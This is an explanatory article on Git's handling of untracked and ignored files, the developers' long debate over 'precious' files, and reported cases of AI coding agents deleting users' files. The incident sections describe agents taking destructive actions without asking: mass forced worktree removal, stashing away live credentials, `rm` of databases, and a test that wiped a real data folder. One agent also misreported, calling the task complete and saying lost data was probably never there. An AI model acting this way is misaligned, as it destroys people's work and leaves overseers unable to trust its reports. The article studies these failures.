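| Switching to a branch that has the file | Git refuses to switch | Overwritten silently |
| `git worktree remove` | Git refuses to remove the folder | Deleted silently |

Git has no single ranking of which status is safer. Newren's document describes two further commands that protect both untracked and ignored files. `git apply`, which makes the changes described in a patch, won't overwrite any existing file. `git sparse-checkout`, which limits the working tree to part of a large project, leaves a directory in place if it contains even one ignored file. Git's developers have argued about these differences for years. To judge how safe a file is, an agent needs to know both the file's status and which command will run next.

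The error message about `ideas.txt` presents moving the file and removing it as equally good remedies. An agent that follows the second suggestion deletes the file that Git has just protected. Forcing the switch with `git checkout -f has-ideas` throws away any untracked file in the way, and so does `git reset --hard has-ideas`. `git checkout has-ideas -- .` only copies files from the other branch, but it overwrites `ideas.txt` too. Newren lists this command among the places where Git deletes untracked files by mistake.

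### Why reset and clean are worse together

`git reset --hard` and `git clean -fdx` each leave what the other destroys. The reset discards the edit to `notes.md` and deletes `draft.md`, but keeps `ideas.txt`, `.env` and `data/`. The clean does the reverse. A person who runs either one by mistake still has half of the uncommitted work on disk. After both, only the last commit is left:

```
$ git reset --hard
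$ git clean -fdx
$ ls -A
.git  .gitignore  notes.md
```

The two commands are commonly used together. Git's manual page suggests using `git clean -x`, possibly along with `git restore` or `git reset`, to get a "pristine" directory for testing a build. That is reasonable on a server that downloads a fresh copy of the project for each test, because every file there has just come from the repository. On a computer where someone works, the same commands delete drafts, passwords and data that were never committed.

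Pairs of commands that look milder can be nearly as destructive. `git reset` without `--hard` leaves every file on disk, but it removes `draft.md` from the index, which makes it untracked. `git clean -fd` then deletes it. If an agent checks what the clean would delete before it runs the reset, `draft.md` won't be on the list, so the check has to come after the reset.

An agent might also run `git stash` to save the user's work and then `git clean -fdx` to tidy up. The stash saves `notes.md` and `draft.md`, which the clean would not have deleted anyway. Without `-u` or `-a`, the stash does not save any of the files that the clean deletes.

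### Which losses leave a copy in the repository

Git stores content in an object store inside the `.git` folder, where it files each piece under an identifier calculated from the content. Both `git add` and `git stash` put content there. Deleting a file from the working tree doesn't delete its stored content, so `draft.md` is recoverable after `git reset --hard`:

```
$ git fsck --lost-found
dangling blob <identifier>
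$ git show <identifier>
new chapter
```

A blob is the content of one file, stored without the file's name, and "dangling" means that nothing in the history or the index refers to it any more. The scratch repository has only one, so it is easy to recognise, but a repository with years of work in it may have hundreds, and the user would have to search them for a phrase from the lost draft. The blob also lacks anything the user wrote after the last `git add`.

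The other files usually can't be recovered from Git. Nobody had added the new text in `notes.md`, so Git has no copy of it after a reset. An uncommitted edit to a tracked file can therefore disappear as completely as an untracked file. Git also has no copy of `ideas.txt`, `.env` and `data/` after `git clean`, or of the `.env` that a branch switch overwrote. *Stashing and Cleaning* warns that after `git clean` there is "often no retrieving the content". Git doesn't move the files to the recycle bin first, so the user would need a backup or some other record outside Git.

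Stashed files can be restored with `git stash apply` as long as the stash exists. If an agent runs `git stash drop`, which discards a stash, Git prints the stash's identifier, and `git stash apply` followed by that identifier can still restore the files. `git stash clear`, which discards all stashes at once, prints no identifiers, so the user has to look for them with `git fsck`.

Routine garbage collection eventually deletes these leftovers. Git's manual page for `git checkout` describes this for commits that nothing refers to, and the same process removes dangling blobs. By default, Git keeps them for at least two weeks, but `git gc --prune=now` removes them at once. An agent might well run that command to free space, just as it might run `git clean`, so someone who has just lost a file should stop the agent before looking for the content.

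### Dry runs and force flags

With `-n`, `git clean` prints what it would delete and deletes nothing:

```
$ git clean -ndx
Would remove .env
Would remove data/
Would remove ideas.txt
```

This list is a good way to check whether the command will delete what was intended. Someone who meant to delete only build output would see `.env` and stop. But the list contains only names. It doesn't show which files are ignored and which are untracked, how large or old they are, or whether other copies exist. The whole `data/` directory takes up one line, as it does in `git status`. An agent that already believes untracked files are disposable will take the list as confirmation that it has found the right ones.

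Other commands offer less protection than `git clean`. In the discussion of Newren's proposal, the Git developer Phillip Wood pointed out that `git clean` requires a flag before it deletes anything and has a dry run, so users have a chance to avoid a mistake. Newren agreed, but replied that users don't have that chance when they lose files through checkout, merge, rebase or cherry-pick (the last two copy existing commits to a new place in the history).

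The flag Wood meant is `-f`, for "force". Unless the user has changed the `clean.requireForce` setting, `git clean` won't delete files without it. This protects people who type `git clean` to find out what it does. It does much less to stop someone who has decided to delete the files, because the flag is easy to add without thinking and nearly every published example of the command includes it. The agent in the opening scene typed `-fd` on its first attempt.

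With `-i`, `git clean` lists the files it would delete and lets the user narrow the list by pattern or number, or confirm each deletion separately. This suits a person who knows what the files are, but an agent would have only their names to go on unless it opened them first.

"Force" also has a different meaning in each command. In `git clean` it is close to a formality, since the command does nothing useful without it. In `git checkout -f` it lets Git discard edits and any untracked files in the way, and in `git worktree remove --force` it turns off the check for unsaved work. An agent used to adding `-f` to `git clean` could easily add it to the other two after an error message, but those errors usually mean that the command would destroy something.

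`git clean -fd` skips an untracked folder that is itself a Git repository, such as another project someone has cloned there. With a second `-f`, `git clean -ffd` deletes that folder, including the `.git` directory that holds its commit history. Any commits that nobody had pushed elsewhere are lost.

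## The git developers' dispute over whether ignored files are expendable

Git overwrites an ignored file without warning when a user switches to a branch that has a file at the same path, and people who lose work this way often think they have found a bug. In *[RFC] Define "precious" attribute and support it in `git clean`*, Thiel (2023) asked Git's developers for a way to mark ignored files worth keeping. Junio Hamano, who maintains Git, replied on 10 October 2023 that "ignored" had always meant "not tracked, not to be tracked, and expendable". He added that Git lacked a class for files that are ignored but not expendable, and supported the idea of creating one.

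Later in the discussion, Hamano reduced the matter to two questions about a file: whether it is a candidate for tracking, and whether a command should stop rather than remove it to make room for something else.

| Status | Candidate for tracking? | Should Git stop rather than remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Untracked | Yes | Yes |
| Ignored | No | No |
| Precious (proposed) | No | Yes |

Listing an untracked file in `.gitignore` keeps it out of ordinary commits but also allows Git to overwrite it. A user who lists `.env` to keep a password out of commits usually doesn't know about the second effect.

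### Early requests

By the end of 2023, people had been asking for precious files on and off for about 14 years, according to Newren. Hamano was fairly sure he had brought the word "precious" into Git discussions from GNU arch, an older version control system. The developers had added the `--no-overwrite-ignore` option as a stopgap, but it protects files only when the user remembers to type it.

Hamano's "always" may overstate how consistently Git treated ignored files as expendable. In the discussion of Nguyễn (2018), *[RFC] Introduce "precious" file concept*, the developer Ævar Arnfjörð Bjarmason traced the overwriting to a change made in March 2007. The change fixed a reported bug that stopped Git from switching branches when the same path was a file on one branch and a directory on the other, but it also let Git overwrite ignored files. Bjarmason found no sign that anyone had asked for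 that, but warned that the search might have missed something. The developers may well have thought of ignored files as build output from the start, but the overwriting seems to have been partly a side effect of the fix.

### "Precious" against "trashable"

Nguyễn's patch let users mark files as precious in `.gitattributes`, a separate file that assigns settings to paths. `git clean` would then not delete those files, and merges and branch switches would not overwrite them. The patch revived work Nguyễn had begun four years earlier.

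Bjarmason expected the precious setting to work technically but be useless in practice. The people who most need protection don't know that Git treats ignored files as expendable, so they wouldn't know to mark any as precious. He summed up their bug reports, with some exaggeration, as "ZOMG git deleted my file! Is this a bug??" Another developer, Jacob Keller, similarly argued that many people would learn about the setting only after losing real data.

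Bjarmason therefore wrote a patch that would make git stop a merge or branch switch rather than overwrite an ignored file, unless the user had marked the file as "trashable".

The main objection came from brian m. carlson, whose former employer ran servers that tested one branch after another in the same folder. Suppose an older branch contains a committed stylesheet, and a newer branch ignores that file and generates it during the build. After the newer branch is tested, the generated stylesheet is still on disk, and Git has to overwrite it to check out the older branch. Under Bjarmason's patch, Git would stop instead, and someone would have to fix the problem by hand, possibly in the middle of the night. carlson agreed that the proposal would have been the better design originally, but thought that breaking existing automation would probably rule it out.

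One participant asked why such servers didn't already use `-f`, which tells Git to overwrite whatever is in the way. That would fix a script whose owner knew about the change, but carlson pointed out that most people don't read release notes. Hamano also thought a single force option was too broad, because someone might want to force past a merge conflict without agreeing to lose ignored files.

carlson's other example was a packaging script that used `git clean -dfx` to remove proprietary source code before shipping a product. If the command began to spare ignored files, the company could ship its source by accident. This was an argument against extending the new default to `git clean`, which Bjarmason's patch did not do. Nguyễn, however, specifically wanted `git clean -fdx` to spare a personal settings file called `config.mak`. The two patches overlapped, but their authors were partly solving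 different problems.

Several people looked for a compromise:

- Per Lundberg suggested making protection optional at first and turning it on by default in a future Git 3.0. Hamano saw no need for a breaking change, since projects could adopt a precious class whenever they liked.
- Matthieu Moy suggested renaming an ignored file instead of overwriting it, so that `foo` would become `foo~`. Bjarmason feared that beginners would miss the message and commit the renamed files with `git add .`.
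- Nguyễn was working on a "backup log" that would save a file's content before Git overwrote it. Hamano doubted that users could easily find the right state to restore, for example when only one step of a long operation had gone wrong.

Nguyễn (2019) returned with a smaller patch, *Introduce "precious" file attribute*, that covered only `git clean`. Bjarmason objected that this left out the losses people had reported, which came from commands such as `git pull`. Steffen Jost, who taught computer science, said students regularly lost editor settings files that they could not restore themselves. Typically, someone had committed the files by mistake and the students added them to `.gitignore` too late, so switching branches destroyed them. Jost's colleagues were considering a return to Subversion.

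Nguyễn objected that "trashable" would make users configure most files twice. Most patterns in a typical `.gitignore` describe build output, and users would have to repeat them in `.gitattributes`, where patterns work slightly differently. Hamano agreed that "precious" was better for this reason. Clemens Buchacher replied that most users would have nothing to mark, because people rarely commit build output and so Git rarely needs to overwrite it. That seems right for branch switches, but not for `git clean`, whose purpose is to delete build output.

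Neither patch became part of Git. The argument for "precious" was mostly that it wouldn't break scripts people already relied on, and Bjarmason's point about beginners went largely unanswered. That point also applies to coding agents, since a precious mark could guide an agent only in projects where somebody had thought to add one.

### The 2021 repairs

Most Git commands were already supposed to preserve untracked files. But in 2021, the developers found many cases where Git deleted untracked files it should have kept, or kept ignored files it should have deleted. A series of patches that September fixed most of them. Other patches added warnings to the manual about commands that destroy untracked files on purpose, and comments in the source code marking places where Git might still destroy them by mistake.

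Newren brought this up in reply to Thiel's proposal two years later, to warn about the work involved. Besides `git clean`, a precious class would affect merging, branch switching, `git status`, `git stash`, `git reset` and the documentation. Newren suspected that `git stash` still had some of the old faults. Newren also admitted to sometimes opposing precious files, mostly because of the effort and the risk of new errors.

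### Newren's design of December 2023

The design document that Newren wrote next, with Thiel's help, divides ignored files into precious ones and "trashable" ones, which Git would treat as it treats all ignored files now. Users would mark the precious files with a dollar sign in `.gitignore`:

```
*.log
$.config
!important.log
```

Here Git would ignore log files and treat them as expendable, ignore `.config` but keep it, and not ignore `important.log`. Thiel had first suggested `.gitattributes`, as Nguyễn had. Hamano preferred to extend `.gitignore`, so that nobody would have to work out what happens when one file lists a path as ignored and the other lists it as precious.

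The design changes what `git clean` deletes:

| Option | Deletes now | Would delete under the design |
|---|---|---|
| `-X` | All ignored files | Trashable files |
| `-x` | Untracked and all ignored files | Untracked and trashable files |
| `--all` (new) | Not available | Untracked, trashable and precious files |

Thiel's original proposal had kept `-x` as it was and added a separate option to spare precious files. Josh Triplett, who worked on it with Thiel, worried about people who were used to `git clean -xdf` removing everything. Hamano replied that sparing precious files was surely the reason for marking them. An agent that runs `git clean -fdx` out of habit would benefit if `-x` spared precious files by default, but it would probably not add a separate option to protect them.

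`git status --short --ignored` would show precious files with `$$` instead of `!!`. The existing output formats for scripts would keep one symbol for both precious and trashable files, since older scripts might not handle a new one. A program would have to use a new format to tell the two apart.

Newren called the division into neat categories "actually a bit of a lie", since Git once treated untracked files as expendable and some commands still delete them. Newren expected that the places where Git wrongly deletes untracked files would probably endanger precious files too. The design also postponed support for `git reset --hard`. The list of commands that a minimum version had to support began with branch switching and merging, and it did not include `git clean`.

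Newren rejected the "trashable" default for the reasons raised in 2018 and 2019, but wrote that the default might have been reasonable if Git did not already have so many users.

Under this design, users could not always protect a file on their own. A project's `.gitignore` takes priority over a user's private ignore lists, and the Linux kernel's `.gitignore` contains the pattern `.*`, which matches every name that begins with a dot. Thiel pointed out that `$.config` in a private list would therefore have no effect, and the kernel's developers would have to add the line to the project's `.gitignore`.

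### Accidental deletion against accidental publication

People on the same project often have different versions of Git, so the developers had to consider how an older version would read the new marks. It would take `$.config` as a pattern for a file whose name really begins with a dollar sign. Unless another pattern matched, `.config` would then be untracked. Phillip Wood had suggested a different syntax:

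```
#(keep)
.config
```

An older Git would skip the first line as a comment and treat `.config` as an ordinary ignored file.

Newren argued that it was better for an older Git to treat the file as untracked. If `git add .` picks it up by accident, people can still notice before the commit, before the push, or during code review, but they can't undo the deletion if Git deletes the file. Wood replied that if the file contains a secret, review is probably too late, because other people can already read it. Newren accepted this, and Hamano named it as one of two remaining worries about the dollar sign. The other was that people working on projects that already ignore such files would lose their current protection against `git add .`.

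Some of these messages describe plain `git clean -f` as a threat to ignored files, but without `-x` or `-X` it deletes only untracked ones, which changes the comparison. In an older Git, the two syntaxes would work out like this:

| Command in an older Git | With `$.config` (file is untracked) | With `#(keep)` (file is ignored) |
|---|---|---|
| `git add .` | Adds the file | Leaves it out |
| Switching to a branch that has the file | Git refuses | Overwrites it |
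| `git clean -f` | Deletes it | Keeps it |
| `git clean -fx` | Deletes it | Deletes it |
| `git clean -fX` | Keeps it | Deletes it |

Newren was right about branch switches, but the dollar sign would have made the most basic form of `git clean` more dangerous in older versions of Git. The case for the dollar sign therefore depends mainly on how often people lose files to switches and merges compared with cleaning. According to Bjarmason, most of the complaints behind the 2018 discussion were about switches and merges.

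Newren also found a way to let projects choose for each file:

```
.env.secret
$.env.secret
```

When several patterns match a file, Git follows the last one. A new version would treat the file as precious, while an older version would apply only the first line and ignore the file. Anyone more worried about deletion during a branch switch could leave out the first line. This is sensible, since whether deletion or accidental publication is worse depends on the file. A company can usually replace a leaked password, though it can't undo whatever a thief did in the meantime. Kernel settings are harmless if published, but may take hours to choose again if deleted.

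On 19 January 2024 Hamano tentatively favoured the dollar sign, so that work on the rest of the feature could begin. Wood still found it unintuitive, but agreed that reading the new syntax was a small part of the job.

### Thiel's gix clean

Thiel first built the feature in gitoxide, a separate implementation of Git written in Rust. In February 2024 Thiel told the mailing list that `gix clean`, gitoxide's version of `git clean`, now supported precious files. The command had taken two days to write, after what felt to Thiel like months of work on the code that searches folders and sorts their contents.

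Thiel gave a longer account on GitHub under the name Byron, in *gix clean*. In gitoxide's own project folder, `git clean` with `-x` offered to delete `.idea/` and `.vscode/`, which hold editor settings, and did not show which entries were ignored and which were untracked. `gix clean` marks the difference with symbols and shows precious files only if the user asks for them with `-p`. It also deletes nothing until the user adds `-e`, for "execute". (An agent that confuses the two tools could get a surprise, since `-e` has a different meaning in `git clean`.)

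Thiel wrote that it was wonderful to be able to clean a project without fear of destroying anything valuable. This is one developer's opinion of their own tool, but the working version shows that the dollar-sign rules are practical for cleaning. The tool was somewhat slower than `git clean` on the largest projects Thiel tried. GitoxideLabs' release note *gix-ignore v0.11.0* still calls precious files an "experimental notion".

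Only gitoxide offers this protection. If a user puts `.vscode/` and then `$.vscode/` in `.gitignore`, `gix clean` will spare the folder, but ordinary `git clean -fdx` will delete it. To benefit from the protection, an agent would have to know about `gix clean` and choose to use it.

### Whether Git itself supports precious files

No released version of Git is known to support precious files, and the mailing list shows the feature still missing well after Newren's design:

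- **February 2025:** Shapovalov (2025), in *[PATCH 1/3] clean, dir*, proposed a setting for files that `git clean` should always spare, after creating an alias that repeated the `-e` option about 20 times. Hamano liked having a separate list but objected that other commands would not respect it, and wrote that Git would "eventually want to add" a precious class.
- **July 2025:** Lovelace (2025), in *Precious files and the .jj directory*, asked about the folder in which Jujutsu, another version control system, stores its data. Deleting it can destroy a great deal of work. Hamano replied that Git still supported only "ignored and expendable". Newren advised choosing between protection from deletion and protection from accidental commits "until someone pushes that effort".
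- **January 2026:** in reply to Zabłocki (2026), *Idea regarding GIT*, who wanted Git to leave local edits to `.env` files alone, Oswald Buddenhagen pointed to Newren's document as the last discussion of precious files.

A release later in 2026 could have changed this. Anyone can check an installed version in an empty folder:

```
git init precious-test
cd precious-test
echo '$keep.txt' > .gitignore
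echo 'hello' > keep.txt
git status --short --ignored
```

A Git without the feature lists `keep.txt` with `??`, as an untracked file. Under Newren's design, it would have `$$` beside it.

### What the convention allows an agent to infer

An agent that reads "ignored" as "expendable" is following Git's own convention, and Hamano's messages support that reading almost word for word. But Git's developers have also said for years that the convention is inadequate, because some ignored files are valuable and Git gives users no way to mark them. They kept it largely to avoid breaking existing scripts and builds.

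The convention is also narrower than an agent might assume. Hamano's second question was about a file that is in the way of something Git has to write, which is usually not the case in a tidy-up. The convention also doesn't support the agent that Mills quoted, because the files in that case were untracked, and Git's developers spent part of 2021 fixing commands that wrongly deleted such files.

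## Reported cases of agents deleting untracked and ignored files

In March 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor was syncing two copies of a project when it removed a running application's login credentials. Kunze (2026) reported the case on Cursor's forum in *Cursor deleting critical files on remote pi by git commands*. One copy was on a Windows PC, and the other was on a remote Raspberry Pi, the small computer that ran the application. Kunze knew little about Git and left it to the agent, with the request to "git and sync", meaning that both copies should end up clean and on the same commit.

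Git on the Pi had rejected a push from the PC because the working tree there was not clean. The folder contained edited files, stray copies and several untracked credential files that the application needed. The agent connected to the Pi and ran this command:

```
git stash push -u -m 'pre-sync 2026-03-22 PC merge'
```

The `-u` moved the untracked files out of the folder and into the stash. The push then succeeded and the two copies matched, so the agent had done what Kunze asked, but a live system no longer had its credentials. The only recorded reason is in the command, where the stash is labeled as preparation for a merge. Nothing suggests that the agent had looked at the credentials and judged them worthless. It cleared them along with all the other files that made the folder unclean.

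The `-u` may have been unnecessary. Git can let a push update the files on the receiving machine, and its built-in check for this looks only for changes to tracked files. If that check rejected the push, a plain `git stash` would probably have been enough. But the rejection may have come from a script the Pi's owner had installed, which could apply any rule.

Kunze could probably get the files back. A Cursor employee replied that `git stash apply` should restore them, and gave a way to extract single untracked files if the rest of the stash caused conflicts:

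```
git show stash@{0}^3:path/to/file > path/to/file
```

This works because Git stores the untracked part of a stash as a separate commit. The thread closed without any confirmation that Kunze had recovered the files.

This is one of the better documented cases. Kunze gave the exact command, the software versions and the conversation ID, and the employee agreed that the agent should have inspected the Pi and asked first.

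### A test that deleted real data

A Cursor user lost gitignored data on 13 July 2026 and described the loss in *Include `.gitignore`ed files in checkpoint*. The user wrote soon afterwards that the most valuable data is often gitignored. The user's application kept everything in an ignored folder called `data/`, which held characters the user had created, chat logs, API keys and the private keys to an identity on a peer-to-peer network.

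During a long refactor, an agent wrote a new test using the project's test helper, which deletes everything in a given data folder and then starts the application with that folder. All the other tests used a new temporary folder, but the agent's test used the real `data/`, so running it deleted everything in there.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and no Git command was involved. Someone watching the agent's commands would have seen only `deno test`, which runs the project's tests. The deletion was in the helper's code:

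```
fs.rmSync(dataPath, { recursive: true, force: true })
```

The user suspected that the agent chose the real folder because the test needed a character that existed only there. So the agent probably didn't reason that ignored files are disposable. But because the folder was ignored, Git had no copy of the data and didn't list anything as missing. The helper also wrote a new basic configuration into the empty folder, so later tests ran normally.

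A few minutes later, the agent found that some files it had been working on were gone. It rewrote them from its plan and reported the task as complete. That evening the user noticed that one character was almost empty, and restored it from GitHub and from a backup outside the project. The user didn't realise until the next day that nearly everything else was missing too. When the user asked about it in the original session, the agent wrongly concluded that the other data "was probably never there / lost earlier".

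The user recovered nothing more. The helper's deletion had bypassed the recycle bin, and the earliest Windows snapshot was from 23:39, five hours after the deletion. Undelete tools were unlikely to work because the drive was set to clear deleted data and the tests had since written many gigabytes to it.

The evidence for the cause is strong. The user published the relevant lines of the helper and the test, and the new configuration file dated from the same minute as the test run. The user accepted some blame for writing a helper that would delete any folder it was given, and for turning off Cursor's automatic review of commands after too many false alarms, though the review would probably have allowed `deno test` anyway.

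### Databases that no longer matched the code

In an older Cursor thread, *Agent deleted databases will'y-nilly*, the agent deleted database files with `rm *db`. According to the user, the agent had found that the existing database didn't match the script for creating one. The files were listed in `.gitignore` and in `.cursorignore`, which restricts what Cursor's agent can read.

The agent apparently assumed the script could rebuild the databases. But the rest of the code had changed since someone wrote the script, and the script no longer worked. Even a working script would normally create empty tables, without the records people had entered.

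The user posted no transcript and didn't mention recovering anything. One person who replied guessed that the model was Claude 3.7, which came out in February 2025. If so, the agent was much less capable than those in the 2026 cases.

### Requests to tidy up

In *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees*, Gaubert (2026) describes asking Claude Code to remove one stale worktree whose folder was already gone. The agent ran `git worktree remove --force`, then mentioned about 30 other worktrees and offered to remove "the ones you don't need anymore". Gaubert answered "Yeah go ahead", expecting the agent to work out which were stale and perhaps show a list. Instead, it ran the same command on every folder in a loop, deleting all 29 active worktrees within about thirty seconds.

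Several of them contained unfinished features, and Git would have refused to remove those without `--force`. In Gaubert's view, the first removal had needed the option, and the agent kept using it for the others. Gaubert doesn't distinguish new files from edits to tracked ones, and the command destroys both.

The agent then pointed out that the branches still existed, but they held only committed work. Gaubert found nothing to restore in the stash or in Git's log of earlier commits. Any staged files might still have been in the object store, which linked worktrees share, but Gaubert doesn't mention looking there. The account is otherwise good evidence, since a named engineer published it on an employer's website with the wording of the request and the full command. Claude Code had displayed that command for approval, but Gaubert had got into the habit of approving without reading.

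In *Claude Code Deleted 92 Images Without Asking*, Boucle writes that a user asked Claude Code to clean up a project directory, approved a vaguely worded prompt, and lost 92 AI-generated artworks to a single `rm -rf`, which deletes folders and their contents without asking for confirmation. The story is hard to check because Boucle doesn't link to the original report. Boucle also doesn't say whether the images were tracked, untracked or ignored, but their permanent loss suggests that they were outside version control, since Git could have restored committed images. The article promotes a tool for blocking such deletions, and it reveals that Boucle is an AI agent.

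*AI Coding Safety Report 2026* (yurukusa, 2026) summarizes two other reports that have issue numbers in Claude Code's public tracker. Issue 49129 describes an `rm -rf` in April that was meant to "clean up" a project directory and destroyed 50 gigabytes. Issue 64559, from June, describes a deletion by wildcard (a pattern that can match many file names) that removed files the user wanted. The summaries are only a sentence or two each and don't mention the files' status in Git. The June deletion may not count as a cleanup, since nobody had requested it.

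Three further reports did involve Git commands. yurukusa's *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days* dates them between 25 April and 8 May 2026 and describes the reporters as unconnected, with different operating systems and versions of Claude Code. But the article's summary doesn't identify the issues and describes the losses only as "uncommitted user work". That could mean edits to tracked files, and if the command was `git reset --hard`, most untracked files would have survived. The reports suggest that the problem wasn't limited to one user's computer, but they can't be counted as losses of untracked or ignored files.

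The agent that Mills quoted to Git's developers was also clearing untracked files, though Mills didn't say what the task was. Mills asked the developers to tell the makers of Claude Code, Codex and other agents to block `git clean`, but nobody replied on the list.

### Attempts to undo agents' work

Some agents deleted files while trying to repair damage that agents had caused. In the case Prejsnar reported to Cursor, the project already had many uncommitted changes when the user asked for a large reorganisation and told the agent not to stop until it had finished every item. Sub-agents made conflicting edits, and the attempt to recover from them wiped earlier work along with the policy files.

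It isn't certain which command deleted the policy files. The report mentions `git reset --hard` and "`git clean`-style cleanup", but says only that these "were reported". The policy files had not been committed. If they had not been staged either, a reset alone would normally have left them in place, so a clean is the more likely cause. The agent then began recreating the lost work without stopping to tell the user. A Cursor employee thought Git was unlikely to have copies and suggested the editor's Timeline, which keeps its own history of files. The thread doesn't record whether that worked.

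Agents that share a folder can also make tracked files look untracked. spikelab's *Claude Code ate my repo* describes ten Claude Code sessions using Git in one repository at the same time. Something removed or damaged the index, and the next `git add` created a new index that listed only one file. `git clean` treats files missing from the index as untracked, so running it at that moment could have deleted almost the whole project from disk. Git would still have had the committed versions, but not any later edits.

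In two other cases, the agent restored an older version of a project. The user in *Cursor deleted 100GB of files from my computer* lost about 100,000 files after asking the agent to do this in Unity, a program for making games. The post doesn't name the command or describe the files, but some of the 100 gigabytes may have been Unity's cache, which the program can rebuild.

In *Codex overwrote months of my local project work*, a user says that Codex replaced local code with old code from the repository without approval, although the user had relied on a mode that was supposed to ask before unsafe actions. Searches of Git's stash and lost objects, the editor's history and older copies of the files found nothing useful. Because old versions of the code replaced newer ones, much of the lost work was probably edits to tracked files rather than untracked files.

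### Issue 40710, where untracked files survived

In late March 2026, a user filed issue 40710 in Claude Code's tracker, claiming that the program silently ran `git reset --hard origin/main` every ten minutes. This command returns tracked files to the latest version fetched from the server. The report became the best known from this period, but it turned out not to involve an agent's decision. AIToolly (2026) repeated the claim and noted that the resets destroyed uncommitted edits to tracked files but did not affect untracked files, which is how the command normally behaves.

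The evidence against Claude Code looked persuasive. In *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent*, Bob (2026) listed more than 95 resets at exact ten-minute intervals in Git's log, and a test in which an edited file reverted on schedule. The user had also found no separate Git process running and had identified Claude Code as the only program using the repository. Bob called the evidence "thorough" and suggested how Anthropic should redesign the feature.

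The user later traced the resets to a tool they had built and were testing locally, and updated the issue to say so. The tool was configured to use the same folder and reset it every time it checked the server. The resets and lost edits were real, but the original explanation was wrong. The log showed when the resets happened but not which program made them, and checking for Git processes ten times a second can miss a command that finishes between checks.

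### The same mistake without an agent

People lost files in a similar way years before coding agents existed. mattias.sundstrom (2016) had accidentally created a Git repository in a folder of existing code. Visual Studio Code, a code editor, then listed all the files as pending changes, because the new repository had no commits to compare them with. The user clicked "Clean all", expecting it to work like an undo button, and it permanently deleted everything. The accepted reply said the feature was working as designed.

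Others added similar stories to the thread. In July 2017, one user chose "Discard All Changes" and reported seeing no warning. That September, another user saw a confirmation prompt but thought "changes" meant things they had changed. The editor was treating the user's entire home folder as a repository, and it had started deleting two years of work files before the user stopped it. Microsoft's archive of the thread is a good source for how people misread the button, but a weaker one for exactly what the software did. The editor's developers later made the dialog clearer and changed its default to leave untracked files alone.

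People confused "not in Git" with "not wanted" before coding agents existed. But in these earlier cases a person clicked the button, even if they understood it badly. Kunze had asked for a sync, and the agent chose the command that removed the credentials, so Kunze had no particular reason to think about those files at that moment.

### What led to the deletions

The cases with the most usable detail compare as follows:

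| What led to the deletion | Account | Command or code | Status of the files | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unclean folder blocked a push | Kunze | `git stash push -u` | Untracked | Likely, but not confirmed |
| A database didn't match its script | *Agent deleted databases will'y-nilly* | `rm *db` | Ignored | None mentioned |
| A test used the real data folder | *Include `.gitignore`ed files in checkpoint* | A test helper | Ignored | One character, from outside copies |
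| A request to tidy up | Gaubert | `git worktree remove --force` | Uncommitted, not specified further | Committed work only |
| A request to tidy up | Boucle | `rm -rf` | Not stated | None |
| Clearing untracked files | Mills | `git clean` | Untracked | Not stated |
| Sub-agents' edits collided | Prejsnar | Reset and clean, as reported | Never committed | Not confirmed |

Mills's agent was the only one that gave the files' Git status as its reason for deleting them. The other agents seem to have had different goals, such as getting a push accepted or making a database match a script. Some of them may also have assumed that untracked files are disposable without writing it down, but there is no way to tell from the reports. The reports are better evidence of a broader failing, that agents deleted files without finding out what was in them. An agent that didn't think untracked files were disposable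 could still do what Kunze's agent did if it never looked at the list.

There does not seem to be a well-documented public case of an agent destroying an `.env` file, a dataset or an editor's settings by running `git clean -fdx`. In the closest reported cases, credentials and data were lost through `git stash -u`, `rm` and a test. `git clean -fdx` certainly deletes such files, so it is dangerous even without a reported incident, but these reports don't show how often agents run it on folders that matter.

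### Whether the users were at fault

Other forum users often replied that the person should have been more careful. In the 100-gigabyte thread, one asked about backups and another thought the project probably had its `.gitignore` "configured incorrectly". In the database thread, someone recommended regular commits, and the user explained that the files were ignored. Some people who lost work agreed they were partly responsible. The Codex user regretted having no backup, and Gaubert regretted approving the clean-up so casually.

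For drafts and unfinished code, the criticism is mostly fair. A commit takes a few seconds, and nobody else sees it until the user pushes. Each of Gaubert's worktrees was already on its own branch, so a rough commit in each would have limited the loss to the edits made after it.

Even so, some time always passes between writing a file and committing it, and an agent can run dozens of commands in that time. Users like Kunze, who give the job to an agent because they don't understand Git, may also not know that they should commit. The agent is then better able than the user to notice that a draft has never been committed.

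The criticism is much weaker for secrets. If Kunze had committed the credentials, `git stash -u` would have left them on the Pi, but everyone with access to the repository could have read them. Listing them in `.gitignore` would have been better, and would have kept them in place here because `git stash -u` skips ignored files. The complaint about configuration therefore has some merit.

However, the same `.gitignore` entry would have let `git clean -fdX` delete the credentials, and let Git overwrite them if the agent switched to a branch with a file of the same name. It also doesn't protect files from `rm` or a badly written test. Agents deleted the databases and the `data/` folder even though both were in `.gitignore`, as good practice recommends.

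Telling people to keep backups outside the project is more useful, because a backup can cover drafts, secrets and data. In the July case, only a backup saved anything. A missing backup explains why a loss was permanent, but it doesn't make the deletion reasonable. None of these accounts mentions an agent asking whether the user had another copy.

### How much the reports can establish

People post on forums when an agent deletes something they wanted, but rarely when it deletes the right files. DoltHub's *Claude Code Gotchas* (2025) describes the ordinary situation, in which Claude Code writes test scripts and builds programs, leaves the results behind, and sometimes deletes them later. The article criticizes Claude Code for often failing to clean up, which let some of the leftovers end up in a commit. Every successful clean-up of this kind deletes untracked files, but nobody has counted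 them, so the handful of losses described here could have come from ten thousand clean-ups or a hundred million.

Catalogues of incidents can't show how likely an agent is to delete files, because they list only failures. yurukusa's catalogue has 93 incidents for Claude Code, of which 14 are file deletions. It is also inconsistent. It lists file deletion as the largest category for every tool, although its figures for Claude Code include 35 incidents of excessive token use, and a later table gives 13 deletions instead of 14.

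Agents' own explanations are weak evidence too. In *Source file deletion*, a user found three source files missing after asking an agent only to look something up in a database. The agent suggested that "a git restore/checkout-like operation" had run. A Cursor employee called this a guess, not a record of what had happened, and asked for the session ID so the company could check which commands had run. But the same reply still assumed that the agent had run a destructive Git command. The user easily restored the files because they were committed.

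A report may not contain enough information to tell whether an agent deleted the files. The user in *Cursor delete files* had repeatedly lost untracked files just after Cursor became unresponsive, but had no logs. A Cursor employee thought the agent couldn't have run a destructive command with that user's settings unless the user had approved it. The employee knew of a pattern of untracked files disappearing after a window reload, and suspected a fault in how Cursor restores earlier states of a project, which would not involve the model's judgement.

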